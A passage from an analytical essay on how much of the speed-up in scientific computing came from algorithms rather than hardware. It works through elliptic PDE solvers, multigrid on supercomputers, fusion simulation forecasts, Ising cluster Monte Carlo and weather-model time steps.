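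Rice admitted most of this. He described the better boundary techniques as "latent in 1945" and said most of the gain came from them. He labeled all six later steps in the history of the general problem "hypothetical", meaning that people could have tried them and someone probably had. He also conceded that many practitioners still doubted the advantage of second-order formulas on complicated problems.

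The choice of elimination as the 1945 method is harder to defend. For Poisson's equation, Rice started from the method that needed the least computation of those available at the time. For the general problem, he started from elimination, although plain sweeps already existed. His 1955 entry for sweeps on the same 800-point grid is 5.5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, about 8,600 times fewer than for elimination. Starting from sweeps would cut the gain from a factor of 12 billion to about 1.4 million.

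The two-dimensional problem with the 1960 method is a baseline that someone could really have run. It needs 7.3 million multiplications, which would take 73 seconds on the 1975 computer. By 1975 the count had fallen only threefold, while hardware performance had doubled ten times. The algorithmic share over those 15 years is 13%. In three dimensions it is 19%, although the 1960 calculation would have taken 22 days even on the 1975 computer.

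The Poisson figures are more reliable because people did use sweeps in 1945, though not on this scale. Doing 437 million multiplications by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 139 years. That count is probably too high, because Rice assumed 3N² sweeps, or 2,700 on the 30-point grid. Stonko and colleagues measured 5,659 sweeps at 64 points per side for a millionfold reduction, which implies about 0.7N² for a thousandfold one, or roughly 620 sweeps on Rice's grid. This correction lowers the solver gain from 270 to about 60, the total gain from 53,000 to about 12,000, and the algorithmic share from 44% to 40%.

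The final count of 8,200 is uncertain too. Rice marked it with one asterisk, which meant that mathematicians had analysed the method but not tested it in practice. Two asterisks marked a guess. In two dimensions, the best method without an asterisk needs about 15,000 multiplications, so the gain from tested methods is a factor of 54, not 800.

Later in 1976, Houstis, Lynch and colleagues, including Rice, tested the higher-order idea on a real computer. *Evaluation of Numerical Methods for Elliptic Partial Differential Equations* (1976) compares the running times of the standard formula and collocation, a fourth-order method that fits smooth cubic pieces to the solution. The tests used 17 two-dimensional problems, many with curved regions, varying coefficients or sharp peaks. Collocation was typically faster when the required accuracy was better than about 1%. At 0.1%, it was faster on 11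 of the 17 problems, sometimes by a very large margin. On the other six, the standard formula was equally fast or slightly faster.

These timings suggest that better formulas did help at the accuracy Rice chose, but that no one could have predicted the factor from theory. Houstis and colleagues considered operation counts reliable for solvers, but thought it was "still open to question" whether theoretical error rates were a good guide at moderate accuracy. The half of the Poisson gain that came from solvers is therefore better supported than the half that came from formulas, and the general problem's gain came entirely from formulas.

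### The forecasts for 1985

Rice thought algorithms for Poisson's equation were close to their limit. He predicted that within five to ten years the count would fall to 300–500 multiplications in two dimensions and 2,500–4,000 in three, with little left to gain after that. The paper's summary gives this as a threefold improvement, while a later passage projects six- to fifteenfold. His forecast of a limit was sound. A three-dimensional grid with 8 points per side has 512 unknowns, so 8,200 multiplications is only 16 per unknown.

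Rice's tables don't include multigrid, although Brandt had described it in 1973. The omission hardly matters for the Poisson problem, because a smooth solution at 0.1% accuracy needs too small a grid for multigrid's advantage to appear. At 50 FLOPs per point, multigrid would need about 26,000 FLOPs on the 8-point grid, more than the tensor-product method needs even when its additions are counted. On the 30-point grid, the FLOP counts of the two methods are within a factor of about two or three.

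For the general problem, Rice forecast further gains of a factor of 500 in two dimensions and 20,000 to 25,000 in three. Much of this was to come from HODIE, an experimental fourth-order method that Rice and Lynch were developing, which could handle curved boundaries with 8 points per side. Rice expected it to save a factor of 25 in two dimensions and 750 in three, and a few times more once perfected. He also expected iterative and adaptive methods to have "a large eventual impact".

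There was much more to gain here, but a large part of it was in the solver. With the 1960 formula on 30 points per side, elimination needs 49 billion multiplications. If multigrid took 1,200 FLOPs per unknown, the rough figure from HPGMG, it would need 32 million FLOPs, about 1,500 times fewer operations with the same formula. It might need more on real curved regions.

The 1976 count also lacked nested dissection, which Rice (1986), in *Parallelism in Solving PDEs*, called a breakthrough that "many people (including myself)" had sought for decades. It eliminates the unknowns in an order that cuts the region into independent pieces, which lowers the exponent for elimination on a cube from 7 to 6. The 1986 paper doesn't return to the forecasts, but Rice wrote in it that researchers were still "very far from the methods that give optimal time or cost".

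### Later comparisons at equal accuracy

*FFT, FMM, or Multigrid?* (Gholami, Malhotra and colleagues, 2014) is the closest successor to Rice's count for Poisson's equation, though it measured time instead of multiplications. It compared how long several solvers took on supercomputers to reach a given accuracy. For a smooth, oscillating solution at about seven digits of accuracy, multigrid with polynomials of degree 14 took 10 seconds on 16 processor cores. Gholami, Malhotra and colleagues estimated that HPGMG, with polynomials of degree 2, would need 77,000 seconds. For a solution with a sharp internal layer, at about two digits, multigrid took 9.4 seconds with degree 1, 1.6 seconds with degree 2 and 3.8 seconds with degree 5.

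Since all these runs used multigrid, the differences come mainly from the discretisation, although HPGMG is a separate program. Higher-order discretisation gained a factor of about 7,700 at seven digits of accuracy, but at most 6 at two digits. The gain depends on scale, measured here by accuracy instead of grid size, so groups that can compute more accurate answers have more to gain from a better formula. Gholami and colleagues also warned that comparing methods at equal numbers of unknowns can mislead, which applies to Keyes's chart.

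Allowing a small error saves much less in most of computing. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, examined 118 standard computer science problems at fixed sizes and error tolerances, ignoring constant factors. Only about a fifth had gained significantly from approximate algorithms. So the large gains Rice found from choosing the right formula for a permitted error may not carry over to other fields.

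Weak baselines are still common. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve fluid equations faster with machine learning than with standard methods. In 60 of them, the standard method was either run at a higher accuracy than the new one or much slower than the best available. One paper had reported a 12-fold speed-up over conjugate gradients and multigrid on a two-dimensional Poisson problem. McGreivy and Hakim found that the new method was 35 to 500 times slower than elimination, which can be the fastest method on a small two-dimensional grid.

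Huang and Stuart (2026) followed the stricter rule in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, which compares classical solvers with neural operators, networks trained on solved examples to predict the solution for new data. One of their three tests was an elliptic problem, fluid flow through porous rock, with multigrid as the classical method. The network was faster at low to moderate accuracy, and multigrid was faster at high accuracy.

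That comparison leaves out the computing needed for training. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a replication in which training one such network took as much computing as 5.7 million classical solves. Even with training excluded, the network's advantage on the elliptic problem came mainly from arithmetic that suits modern chips rather than from fewer FLOPs, so a count of multiplications like Rice's would leave out most of that advantage.

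## Multigrid solvers on the largest parallel machines

Operation counts like those of Keyes and Rice measure arithmetic, but on the largest computers arithmetic rarely takes most of the time. These computers consist of thousands of processors or more, each with its own memory, and a processor that needs a number from another has to wait for it. Multigrid needs very little arithmetic, but it moves information across the whole machine in every cycle. If waiting cancelled most of the time saved on arithmetic, the algorithmic share of the gains would be smaller than the counts suggest.

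### Why coarse grids are expensive

If 4,096 processors share a grid with 2,048 points to a side, each holds a block of 128 × 128 × 128 points. To update these 2.1 million points in one sweep, a processor needs only about 98,000 numbers from its neighbours, the values just outside the faces of its block. Multigrid then moves to coarser grids. On the grid with 16 points to a side, each processor has one point and needs six numbers from its neighbours to update it. The next grid has only 512 points, so seven-eighths of the processors are idle. The arithmetic on these coarse grids takes negligible time, but a message with one number takes almost as long to arrive as a message with a hundred.

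Better programming can reduce this overhead but not remove it, because every value in the solution of an elliptic equation depends on data from the whole domain. Ratnayaka, Fischer and Olson (2026), in *Coarse Solvers for Exascale Solution of Poisson Problems*, note that the coarse-grid solve is the only step whose overhead grows with the number of processors. They cite a flow simulation with 51 billion unknowns on 27,648 graphics processors of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The coarse grid had only 98 million unknowns, but solving for them took 45% of the running time.

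### Weak and strong scaling

Strong scaling means adding processors while the problem stays the same size. If a solver takes 100 seconds on 1,000 processors, it should ideally take 12.5 seconds on 8,000. If it takes 25 seconds, its strong-scaling efficiency is 50%. Weak scaling means enlarging the problem in proportion to the number of processors. With eight times as many unknowns on 8,000 processors, the solver should ideally still take 100 seconds. If it takes 125 seconds, its weak-scaling efficiency is 80%.

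Weak scaling is easier, because each processor keeps a large block of points to work on while messages travel. But, as Dongarra and Keyes pointed out, it succeeds only if the work grows barely faster than the memory. When the points per side double, over-relaxation needs about 16 times the work, so it takes twice as long on a machine eight times larger, even if the processors never wait. Banded elimination needs 128 times the work and takes 16 times as long.

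### Mantle flow on 1.5 million cores

Rudi, Malossi and colleagues (2015), in *An Extreme-Scale Implicit Solver for Complex PDEs*, tested multigrid on a much harder problem than Poisson's equation: the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, where viscosity drops by a factor of a million within 3 km at the boundaries between tectonic plates. They used Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer with 1,572,864 cores at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their program moved each coarser grid onto fewer cores, which shortened communication, and solved the coarsest grid on a single core.

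The weak-scaling efficiency was 97% from 16,384 cores to the whole machine, as the problem grew in proportion to the number of cores and reached 602 billion unknowns. On a fixed problem with 8.3 billion unknowns, 96 times as many cores gave a 32-fold speed-up, an efficiency of 33%. The group had limited access to Sequoia and timed only ten iterations per run, so these figures describe the time per iteration. In smaller tests, the number of iterations stayed between 1,160 and 1,527 while the number of unknowns rose from about 1 million to 36 million, so the full solution would probably scale nearly as well.

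The algorithmic share assumes a fixed problem, and in the strong-scaling test a machine with 96 times the peak speed solved a fixed problem only 32 times faster. Peak speeds therefore overstate the hardware gain, and correcting for this would raise the algorithmic share.

A count of FLOPs also does not include gains from tuning. Rudi and colleagues made their solver more than 1,000 times faster on the same type of machine by reorganising its data, inner loops and messages. Such tuning keeps an old algorithmic gain usable on new hardware but does not reduce the number of operations further.

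### A trillion unknowns per second

The HPGMG benchmark ranks machines by how many unknowns they solve per second in one pass of full multigrid. Ma, Ao and colleagues (2020), in *Solving a trillion unknowns per second with HPGMG on Sunway TaihuLight*, ran it on about 8.5 million cores of the Chinese machine that led the world ranking from June 2016 to June 2018. They solved for 4.4 trillion unknowns, on a grid with 16,384 points to a side, in about 4.2 seconds, a rate of 1.036 trillion per second. Using 512 times as many processors raised the rate 490-fold, a weak-scaling efficiency of 96%.

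The program ran at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of TaihuLight's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷. Most of the shortfall comes from waiting for memory, because each update of a point uses values from six large arrays. Dividing the measured speed by the number of unknowns solved per second gives about 1,160 FLOPs per unknown, close to the rough figure of 1,200 for this benchmark.

### Fourier methods against multigrid

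Gholami and colleagues, whose comparison at equal accuracy showed how large the savings from better formulas can be, also measured how their solvers scale. The table gives the solvers' times on Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas, with about a million unknowns per core.

| Solver | 128 cores | 8,192 cores | Weak-scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.2 s | 0.34 s | 59% |
| HPGMG, polynomials of degree 2 | 2.4 s | 3.4 s | 70% |
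| Their own multigrid, degree 4 | 15.8 s | 17.9 s | 88% |
| Algebraic multigrid, degree 1 | 14.9 s | 15.2 s | 98% |

The Fourier solver scaled worst because it has to rearrange the whole grid between processors several times, but it was still the fastest by a factor of ten. Algebraic multigrid scaled almost perfectly but took 45 times as long. Slow programs often scale well because they spend a small share of their running time waiting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the paper's own multigrid solver and to algebraic multigrid, which had to reduce the mismatch in the equations by 13 orders of magnitude, far more than most users need.

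On 229,376 cores of Titan, at Oak Ridge, the group solved for about 550 billion unknowns. The Fourier method took 11.3 seconds and the fast multipole method took 57.8 seconds. The fast multipole method adds up the influence of all charges but treats each distant cluster as a single charge. The group didn't run their multigrid solver at that size.

Fourier methods need a uniform grid, so a single sharp layer in the solution requires a fine grid everywhere. In the hardest such test, on 32,768 cores of Stampede, the Fourier method used 550 billion unknowns and took 4.9 seconds. Multigrid used 9.8 billion and took 6.6 seconds, and the fast multipole method used 4.3 billion and took 1.8 seconds. Multigrid was still slower than the Fourier method in these timings, although the gap narrowed as the layer became sharper. Gholami and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both adaptive methods considerably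 outperform Fourier methods on such problems.

Multigrid may have a larger advantage on graphics processors. In *Fast(er)PM and Moving Mesh* (2026), multigrid used 1.7 to 2 times less processor time than a Fourier solver to compute gravity in a cosmology code on the Perlmutter supercomputer. Part of the advantage came from gravity changing little between time steps, which let multigrid start from a scaled copy of the previous solution and finish in one or two cycles.

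### Exascale machines

An exascale machine can do at least 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second, and most of the current ones get their speed from graphics processors. Ratnayaka and colleagues used Frontier, Oak Ridge's exascale machine, to simulate flow through a bed of 352,625 pebbles. With 27,648 processes, their program solved for the pressure at 51 billion points in about 0.16 seconds per time step.

The standard way to solve the coarse grid, a cycle of algebraic multigrid, took 0.046 seconds per time step. A replacement method solves many small overlapping regions independently and connects them through a global problem with only a few unknowns per processor. It took 0.017 seconds, 2.7 times faster. But it corrected the error less well, so the pressure solver needed 6.2 iterations per time step instead of 4.8, and the whole step took almost the same time, 0.217 seconds against 0.218. On a small problem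 with eight processes, algebraic multigrid was faster, at 0.121 seconds against 0.137.

Other recent results show the same strength in weak scaling and weakness in strong scaling:

- **Wave equations.** In *A Massively Parallel Three-Grid Preconditioner for the High-Frequency Helmholtz Equation* (2026), a solver with only three grids handled over a trillion unknowns on 32,768 ordinary cores in 87 minutes, with a weak-scaling efficiency of 96.5%. For electromagnetic waves, *Toward Extreme-Scale Full-Wave Maxwell Simulation* (2026) reports 89–91% with 71.7 billion unknowns on 216 graphics processors. Both figures are per application of the solver, and leave out any growth in the number of applications.
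- **Nuclear physics.** *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes a code built around multigrid that ran on El Capitan, Livermore's exascale machine. On a fixed problem, the gain from extra nodes largely stopped after eight, so the group made eight nodes its standard unit.
- **Algebraic multigrid.** In *Reducing Data Movement in the Galerkin Product of Block Algebraic Multigrid* (2026), the efficiency per iteration was 57% on 64 graphics processors. The number of iterations also rose from 19 to 22, which lowers the real efficiency to about 49%. In a test with four graphics processors, the coarsest grid took 51% of the solution time while an ordinary processor handled it. Moving it to the graphics processors made the whole solve 1.9 times faster.

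Calculations without a global solve scale more easily. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (2025) reports 96% weak-scaling efficiency on 37,800 of Frontier's graphics processors for compressible gas flow, in which disturbances travel at a finite speed. Fourier methods can also scale well when they are a small part of the work. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) reports 92% strong and 95% weak scaling on 9,000 Frontier nodes for a code that combines a Fourier calculation with short-range forces.

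### LINPACK and the fraction of peak speed

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a dense system of equations (one with no zeros to skip) by Gaussian elimination. This method does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, so processors rarely wait for memory. In *HPGMG 1.0*, Adams, Brown and colleagues (2014) argued that LINPACK had resembled real applications in the early 1990s but no longer did, and that designing a machine for it could lead to the wrong choices for the machine's users. They proposed HPGMG as a replacement, and counted equations solved instead of FLOPs so that unnecessary arithmetic wouldn't raise the score.

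HPCG, a rival benchmark, uses conjugate gradients to solve a sparse system, in which nearly all coefficients are zero. It still reports FLOP/s, and according to Ma and colleagues, its score doesn't properly account for the extra iterations that some parallel versions need. The gap between dense and sparse problems that Dongarra and Keyes described remains. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the current leader, a machine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, 1% as much.

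A solver that runs at a low fraction of peak speed can still finish much sooner. On TaihuLight's grid, with 16,384 points per side, banded elimination would take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, or 80,000 years at the machine's full peak speed, assuming it had enough memory. Multigrid took 4.2 seconds at 1% of peak.

Keyes made the same point about the compressed tables of weather correlations in *For What Should the Bell Toll?*, a 2025 talk about a prize for fast scientific computing. The compressed method reached a lower percentage of peak speed than the standard one, left processors idle more of the time and scaled less efficiently. But it was ten times faster and drew about 65% of the power, so it used roughly a sixteenth of the energy.

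### Do the two gains multiply?

Johnson objected in 2013 that algorithmic and hardware gains don't simply multiply, because programmers return to simpler, slower solvers when new hardware arrives. Rudi and colleagues set out to show that good solvers can run on the largest machines, but they agreed that the usual approach to hard problems needing 100,000 cores or more was to "retreat to algorithmically suboptimal but easily-parallelizable solvers".

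Recent work on graphics processors shows some of this retreat from full multigrid. *Multi-GPU Acceleration of Interface Problems in FEniCS, with Application to Cardiac Modeling* (2026) found that Jacobi preconditioning, which only rescales each equation, beat algebraic multigrid in some cases. *Solving advection equations with reduction multigrids on GPUs* (2025) describes a method that omits the coarsest grids, which requires more arithmetic but fewer messages. The Frontier experiment is the clearest evidence that algorithmic and hardware gains interact, since algebraic multigrid's advantage over a mathematically weaker coarse solver disappeared as the machine grew.

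The size of the interaction depends on the baseline. If elimination runs at 80% of peak and multigrid at 1%, multigrid loses a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, from its gain in operations. With 1,200 FLOPs per unknown, that is nearly half the doublings it gains over elimination at 64 points to a side, but only about a seventh at 16,384 points. Over-relaxation is a fairer baseline, and it also spends most of its time waiting for memory, so most of the penalty cancels. The remaining penalty comes from the coarse grids, and even the 45% on Summit slows multigrid by less than a factor of two.

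With Rice's constant of 8, over-relaxation would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs on TaihuLight's grid, roughly 1,600 times as many as multigrid used. At the multigrid program's speed, that would take nearly two hours instead of 4.2 seconds. The comparison favours over-relaxation, because Rice's constant is for the simpler equation with uniform coefficients. Even if the coarse grids halved multigrid's advantage, it would still be 800-fold.

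This result comes from experts who had time to tune their programs. An untuned multigrid program could lose much of its advantage, as the 1,000-fold improvement on Sequoia suggests, although an untuned over-relaxation program would be slow too. Johnson's objection therefore probably describes ordinary users better than it does the teams that set records.

The TaihuLight figures also give a rough estimate of the algorithmic share over a longer period. Hardware speed doubled about 41 times between EDSAC in 1949 and the speed HPGMG reached on TaihuLight. Multigrid's 1,600-fold gain relative to over-relaxation is 10.6 doublings, or about 20% of the combined total. This is at the low end of the range for 1950 to 1984, mostly because hardware kept improving after multigrid had reached the minimum number of operations.

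## Fusion and magnet simulations, as the fields reported them

Physicists who simulate fusion reactors and magnets report larger algorithmic gains than those from multigrid, but theirs are harder to check than multigrid's, which anyone can test by counting operations or rerunning it. At face value, the algorithmic share is about half for past fusion simulations, three quarters for a forecast of future ones and 70% for magnets. These shares would count against the simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis, because both fields used large machines. American fusion researchers had the country's first national supercomputer centre, which opened in the late 1970s.

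### The effective-speed chart

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. To study when a plasma becomes unstable, researchers often simulate it as an electrically conducting fluid, a model called magnetohydrodynamics (MHD). Most of the running time of these programs goes to elliptic solves, as Jardin (2005) noted in *Towards Comprehensive Simulation of Fusion Plasmas*, so better solvers speed them up directly.

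The second volume of the Department of Energy's case for simulation, published in 2004, has a chart of progress in fusion simulation since about 1970, taken from Jardin's *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (2003). The vertical axis gives the "effective sustained speed" in equivalent gigaflops (billions of FLOPs per second). Neither document defines the term, but the natural reading is that a program running at 10 gigaflops has an effective speed of 1,000 gigaflops if its method needs a hundredth of the FLOPs that an older method needed.

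One line on the chart shows hardware speed, from Cray machines to Japan's Earth Simulator. The line for MHD rises well above it, and its gains are labeled as coming from new time-stepping methods, higher-order formulas and better linear solvers. The hardware line uses sustained speeds, which is fairer than peak speeds because these programs reached only 2–10% of peak.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, read the chart as showing that non-hardware gains were about as large as hardware gains. Grace also warned that the chart "does not come with much explanation" and that its examples were probably chosen to show progress, because the document it appears in seems intended to win support for such simulations. The chapter with the chart includes a request for about $20 million a year for 5 to 15 years to build a complete model of a fusion reactor.

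The chart doesn't give the problem size, the required accuracy or the baseline method for its effective speeds. These omissions matter more than the motive because the share of progress in solving Poisson's equation ranged from zero to one half depending on such choices.

### Twelve orders of magnitude for ITER

Keyes made a bolder claim about ITER, the tokamak that seven partners are building in southern France. *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers* (Sipics, 2006) reported Keyes's estimate that simulating a typical ITER experiment, or "shot", with the usual methods would take about 10²⁴ FLOPs. Keyes expected better algorithms to cut this to 10¹⁵, and faster computers to supply another three orders of magnitude over the next decade. Keyes summarized the forecast as "hardware 3, software 9", which attributes 75% of the orders of magnitude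 to algorithms.

The twelve orders of magnitude come from scaling up a simulation of CDX-U, a small tokamak at Princeton. Jardin and Keyes (2007), in *Coarse Grained Roadmap for M3D Development*, compared the two machines as follows.

| | CDX-U | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the plasma's cross-section | 0.22 m | 2 m |
| Thickness of the thinnest layer | 2 mm | 0.08 mm |
| Grid zones | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ |
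| Time for an instability to grow | 2 × 10⁻⁴ s | 7 × 10⁻² s |
| Longest stable time step | 2 × 10⁻⁹ s | 7 × 10⁻¹² s |
| Zones × time steps | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁴ |

ITER's plasma is both larger and hotter, and hotter plasmas form thinner layers. It therefore needs ten million times as many zones and, because instabilities grow more slowly while the time step shrinks, 100,000 times as many steps. Jardin and Keyes proposed to make up the difference like this:

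| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| More processors | 1.5 |
| Faster and better-used processors | 1.5 |
| Adaptive grids | 4 |
| Implicit time steps | 3 |
| Higher-order elements | 1 |
| Coordinates that follow the magnetic field | 1 |

**Adaptive grids** use fine zones only where the solution changes quickly. Jardin and Keyes assumed that thin layers fill 1% of ITER's volume, that zones elsewhere can be 100 times wider, and that zones inside the layers must be fine only in the direction across them. These assumptions reduce the number of zones by a factor of 1 / (10⁻⁴ × 0.02), or 500,000, but they counted only a factor of 10,000. A simulation of fuel pellets entering a plasma had already achieved a reduction of about 10,000, using 113,408 cells instead of a uniform grid with 1,024 points per side.

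Implicit time steps can be much longer than explicit ones. An explicit step computes each new value directly from the current ones, and it becomes unstable if the fastest wave crosses more than about one zone per step. In ITER, these waves can be a million times faster than anything researchers want to study. An implicit step avoids this limit by solving for all the new values together, which requires solving large systems of equations like those of the elliptic problems. Keyes assumed that an implicit step takes a thousand times as much computation as an explicit one but that a million times fewer steps are needed, which reduces the total computation by a factor of a thousand.

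**Higher-order elements** reach the same accuracy with fewer pieces, as Rice's better formulas did. For a two-dimensional test problem, Jardin and Keyes estimated savings of 1.7-fold with 10 simple elements per side, 30-fold with 100 and 440-fold with 1,000. **Coordinates that follow the magnetic field** help because the plasma changes much more slowly along the field lines than across them. A plasma turbulence program had saved a factor of 100 this way.

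These gains all depend on scale, most clearly the gain from implicit steps. Jardin and Keyes thought that about 100 implicit steps per growth time would be accurate enough. Each implicit step takes 1,000 times as much work as an explicit one. ITER needs 10¹⁰ explicit steps per growth time, so implicit steps cut the number of steps by a factor of 10⁸ and the total work by 10⁵. CDX-U needs only 10⁵ explicit steps, so implicit steps cut the number by a factor of 1,000 and the total work stays the same. McCurdy, Stechel and colleagues (2002) gave a similar rule of thumb in *Theory and Modeling in Nanoscience*: implicit methods usually save work when the fast motions are at least 100 times faster than the ones of interest, and probably don't when the ratio is 10 or less. A group whose computer could handle only small tokamaks would have had little reason to use implicit methods.

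### Problems with the forecast

The starting point of 10²⁴ is a weak baseline. Keyes described it as the computation needed with "today's most commonly used algorithmic technologies", but Jardin (2006), in *Looking towards the future*, called it a "brute force" extrapolation that assumes explicit steps, simple elements and a uniform grid. Fusion programs had already moved away from this approach. Jardin's own chart attributes some of the past gains to partially implicit and semi-implicit steps, so the forecast counts part of that progress twice. Keyes also told Sipics that for any starting year and any field, "someone can make the case that algorithmic advances have outpaced Moore's law", but such cases are easy to make when one can choose the starting point.

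The size of the gap is also uncertain. *Required Resources*, a slide from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), where Jardin worked, uses a different formula for the smallest scale a simulation must resolve. With that formula, CDX-U needs about 10¹⁰ zone-steps and ITER about 10¹⁷, a gap of seven orders of magnitude instead of twelve.

The 10²⁴ figure also seems to count zones times steps, although each zone takes many FLOPs per step. It covers only about 1.4 seconds of plasma (2 × 10¹¹ steps of 7 × 10⁻¹² seconds), while ITER's designers want shots that last minutes. Simulating a full ITER shot would therefore take far more FLOPs than Keyes's figure.

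The software gains may not multiply to the full nine orders of magnitude. The estimate for adaptive grids already assumes coarse zones along the layers, which are part of what the field-following coordinates are meant to provide. Keyes acknowledged that the best solvers have much more trouble with higher-order formulas than with simple ones. The estimates for adaptive grids and implicit steps leave some room for such losses, because Jardin and Keyes claimed smaller gains than they had calculated.

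### What had arrived by 2026

Hardware has delivered the expected three orders of magnitude, but late. The fastest computer in June 2006 ran the LINPACK benchmark at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten years later the leader was TaihuLight, which was about 330 times faster. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 7,800 times faster than the 2006 machine.

The software side is harder to assess, although most of the methods on the list are now in use. The main MHD program from Jardin's group, M3D-C1, combines higher-order elements with fully implicit steps and can adapt its grid. But its implicit steps long relied on direct solvers, which are variants of elimination and scale poorly. *Developing Fast Solvers for Flagship MHD Tokamak Code M3D-C1* reports that developers have added multigrid in the direction around the ring and have begun work on it for the cross-section.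 Multigrid for the cross-section was still a research problem in 2025. The assumption that an implicit step takes as much computation as a thousand explicit steps therefore depends on a solver that the program did not yet fully have.

None of these accounts gives a measured gain for a simulation of ITER, so the best evidence is indirect. In a later reply to NERSC, the American supercomputing centre that grew out of the fusion centre, Jardin wrote that all the group's calculations of ITER-sized tokamaks were "now under-resolved", meaning their grids were too coarse. If the full nine orders of magnitude had been achieved, simulating a shot would take 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about a thirtieth of what the largest plasma calculations used in 2004 to simulate much less. A petaflop machine (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) running at 5% of its peak would finish in 20 seconds. So the techniques came into use, but they fell well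 short of the predicted reduction in computation.

The main score of the US Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024, combined hardware and software gains in a single ratio, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms. The project tested new versions of scientific programs, including a fusion code, on exascale machines and aimed for at least a 50-fold improvement over the machines of about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in use when it began. An exascale machine is itself 50 times faster than those, so a program could reach the target with no algorithmic gain.

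### Magnets and cluster updates

According to the Department of Energy's 2004 volume, the physicist David Landau claimed that faster computers sped up simulations of model magnets by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while theory and algorithms added another seven. Theory and algorithms would then account for 70% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Grace repeated the claim but called it anecdotal.

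The hardware figure looks too low. The previous page of the same volume equates Moore's law with ten doublings in 15 years. At that rate, hardware would double about 17 times in 25 years, a gain of five orders of magnitude. If the seven orders from algorithms are right, the algorithms' share of the combined orders of magnitude falls to 58%.

The mechanism behind the algorithmic gain, by contrast, is well understood. The standard model of a magnet, the Ising model, is a grid of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts the alignment. A Monte Carlo simulation changes the spins at random, with probabilities chosen so that each arrangement appears as often as it would in a real magnet at the same temperature. The older method, the Metropolis algorithm, tries flipping one spin at a time. It always accepts a flip that lowers the energy and sometimes accepts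 one that raises it.

This works well except near the critical temperature, where the magnet is about to lose its overall alignment. Aligned patches of every size appear there, up to the size of the grid. A spin that flips inside a patch soon flips back because all its neighbours point the other way. Only flips at the edges of a patch have a lasting effect, so a large patch changes very slowly. *An introduction to Monte Carlo methods* (2014) reports that a fresh arrangement in two dimensions takes about L^2.17 sweeps, where L is the number of spins along each side. This is close to the n² sweeps that simple relaxation needs for Poisson's equation, for a similar reason. Both methods pass information only between neighbours.

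Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found a way around this in 1987 by changing whole groups of spins at once, and Ulli Wolff simplified it two years later. Wolff's algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a spin at random.
2. Look at each neighbour that points the same way, and add it to the cluster with probability 1 − exp(−2J/kT), where J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.
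3. Do the same for the neighbours of each spin added, until the cluster stops growing.
4. Flip the whole cluster.

At the critical temperature in two dimensions, the probability in step 2 is about 59%. With that formula, the simulation can accept every cluster flip and still produce each arrangement with the right frequency. According to *Cluster Monte Carlo algorithms and their applications*, the number of steps the Swendsen–Wang method needs grows more slowly than L^0.3, and possibly only as log L. The next table uses L^0.3 and ignores constant factors.

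| Spins per side | Sweeps, one spin at a time | Sweeps, clusters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 2 | 70 |
| 64 | 8,200 | 3.5 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 million | 8 | 400,000 |

Several groups have measured these growth rates, so the evidence for a large gain is much better than for fusion. But cluster updates alone would give a gain of seven orders of magnitude only on a grid with about 1,700 to 5,600 spins per side, far larger than physicists used in 1970. The claim must therefore apply to very large grids or include other improvements. As with multigrid, the gain depends on grid size, so a high algorithmic share here doesn't suggest that physicists were short of computing power.

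The gain is also smaller for many of the problems that physicists study. In three dimensions, the Swendsen–Wang method can't remove the slowdown completely, according to *Dynamic critical behavior of the Swendsen--Wang Algorithm for the three-dimensional Ising model*. Away from the critical temperature there is little slowdown to remove, and *New Monte Carlo algorithms for classical spin systems* predicts that the method will beat Metropolis only near that temperature. At much higher temperatures, clusters shrink to about one spin, and according to *Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods* (2009), Metropolis is faster because building clusters takes extra work. For simulations that cover a wide range of temperatures, it makes sense to combine the two methods.

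## Longer time steps and cheaper transforms in weather models

Fusion researchers expected implicit time steps to cut the work of simulating a reactor a thousandfold. Weather forecasters have used such steps for decades and have measured much of what they save. The best record comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has issued global forecasts since 1979. From then until 2022, documented algorithmic improvements cut the computation its model needed by a factor of about 6 to 12, while its computers became 28 million times faster. Even with generous guesses for the undocumented savings, algorithms account for no more than about a quarter of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

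### Why explicit steps are short

Explicit weather models face the same stability limit as explicit fusion simulations: the fastest wave can't cross more than about one grid spacing per step. In symbols,

Δt ≤ κ Δx / c

where Δt is the time step, Δx the grid spacing, c the speed of the fastest wave, and κ a number close to one that depends on the scheme.

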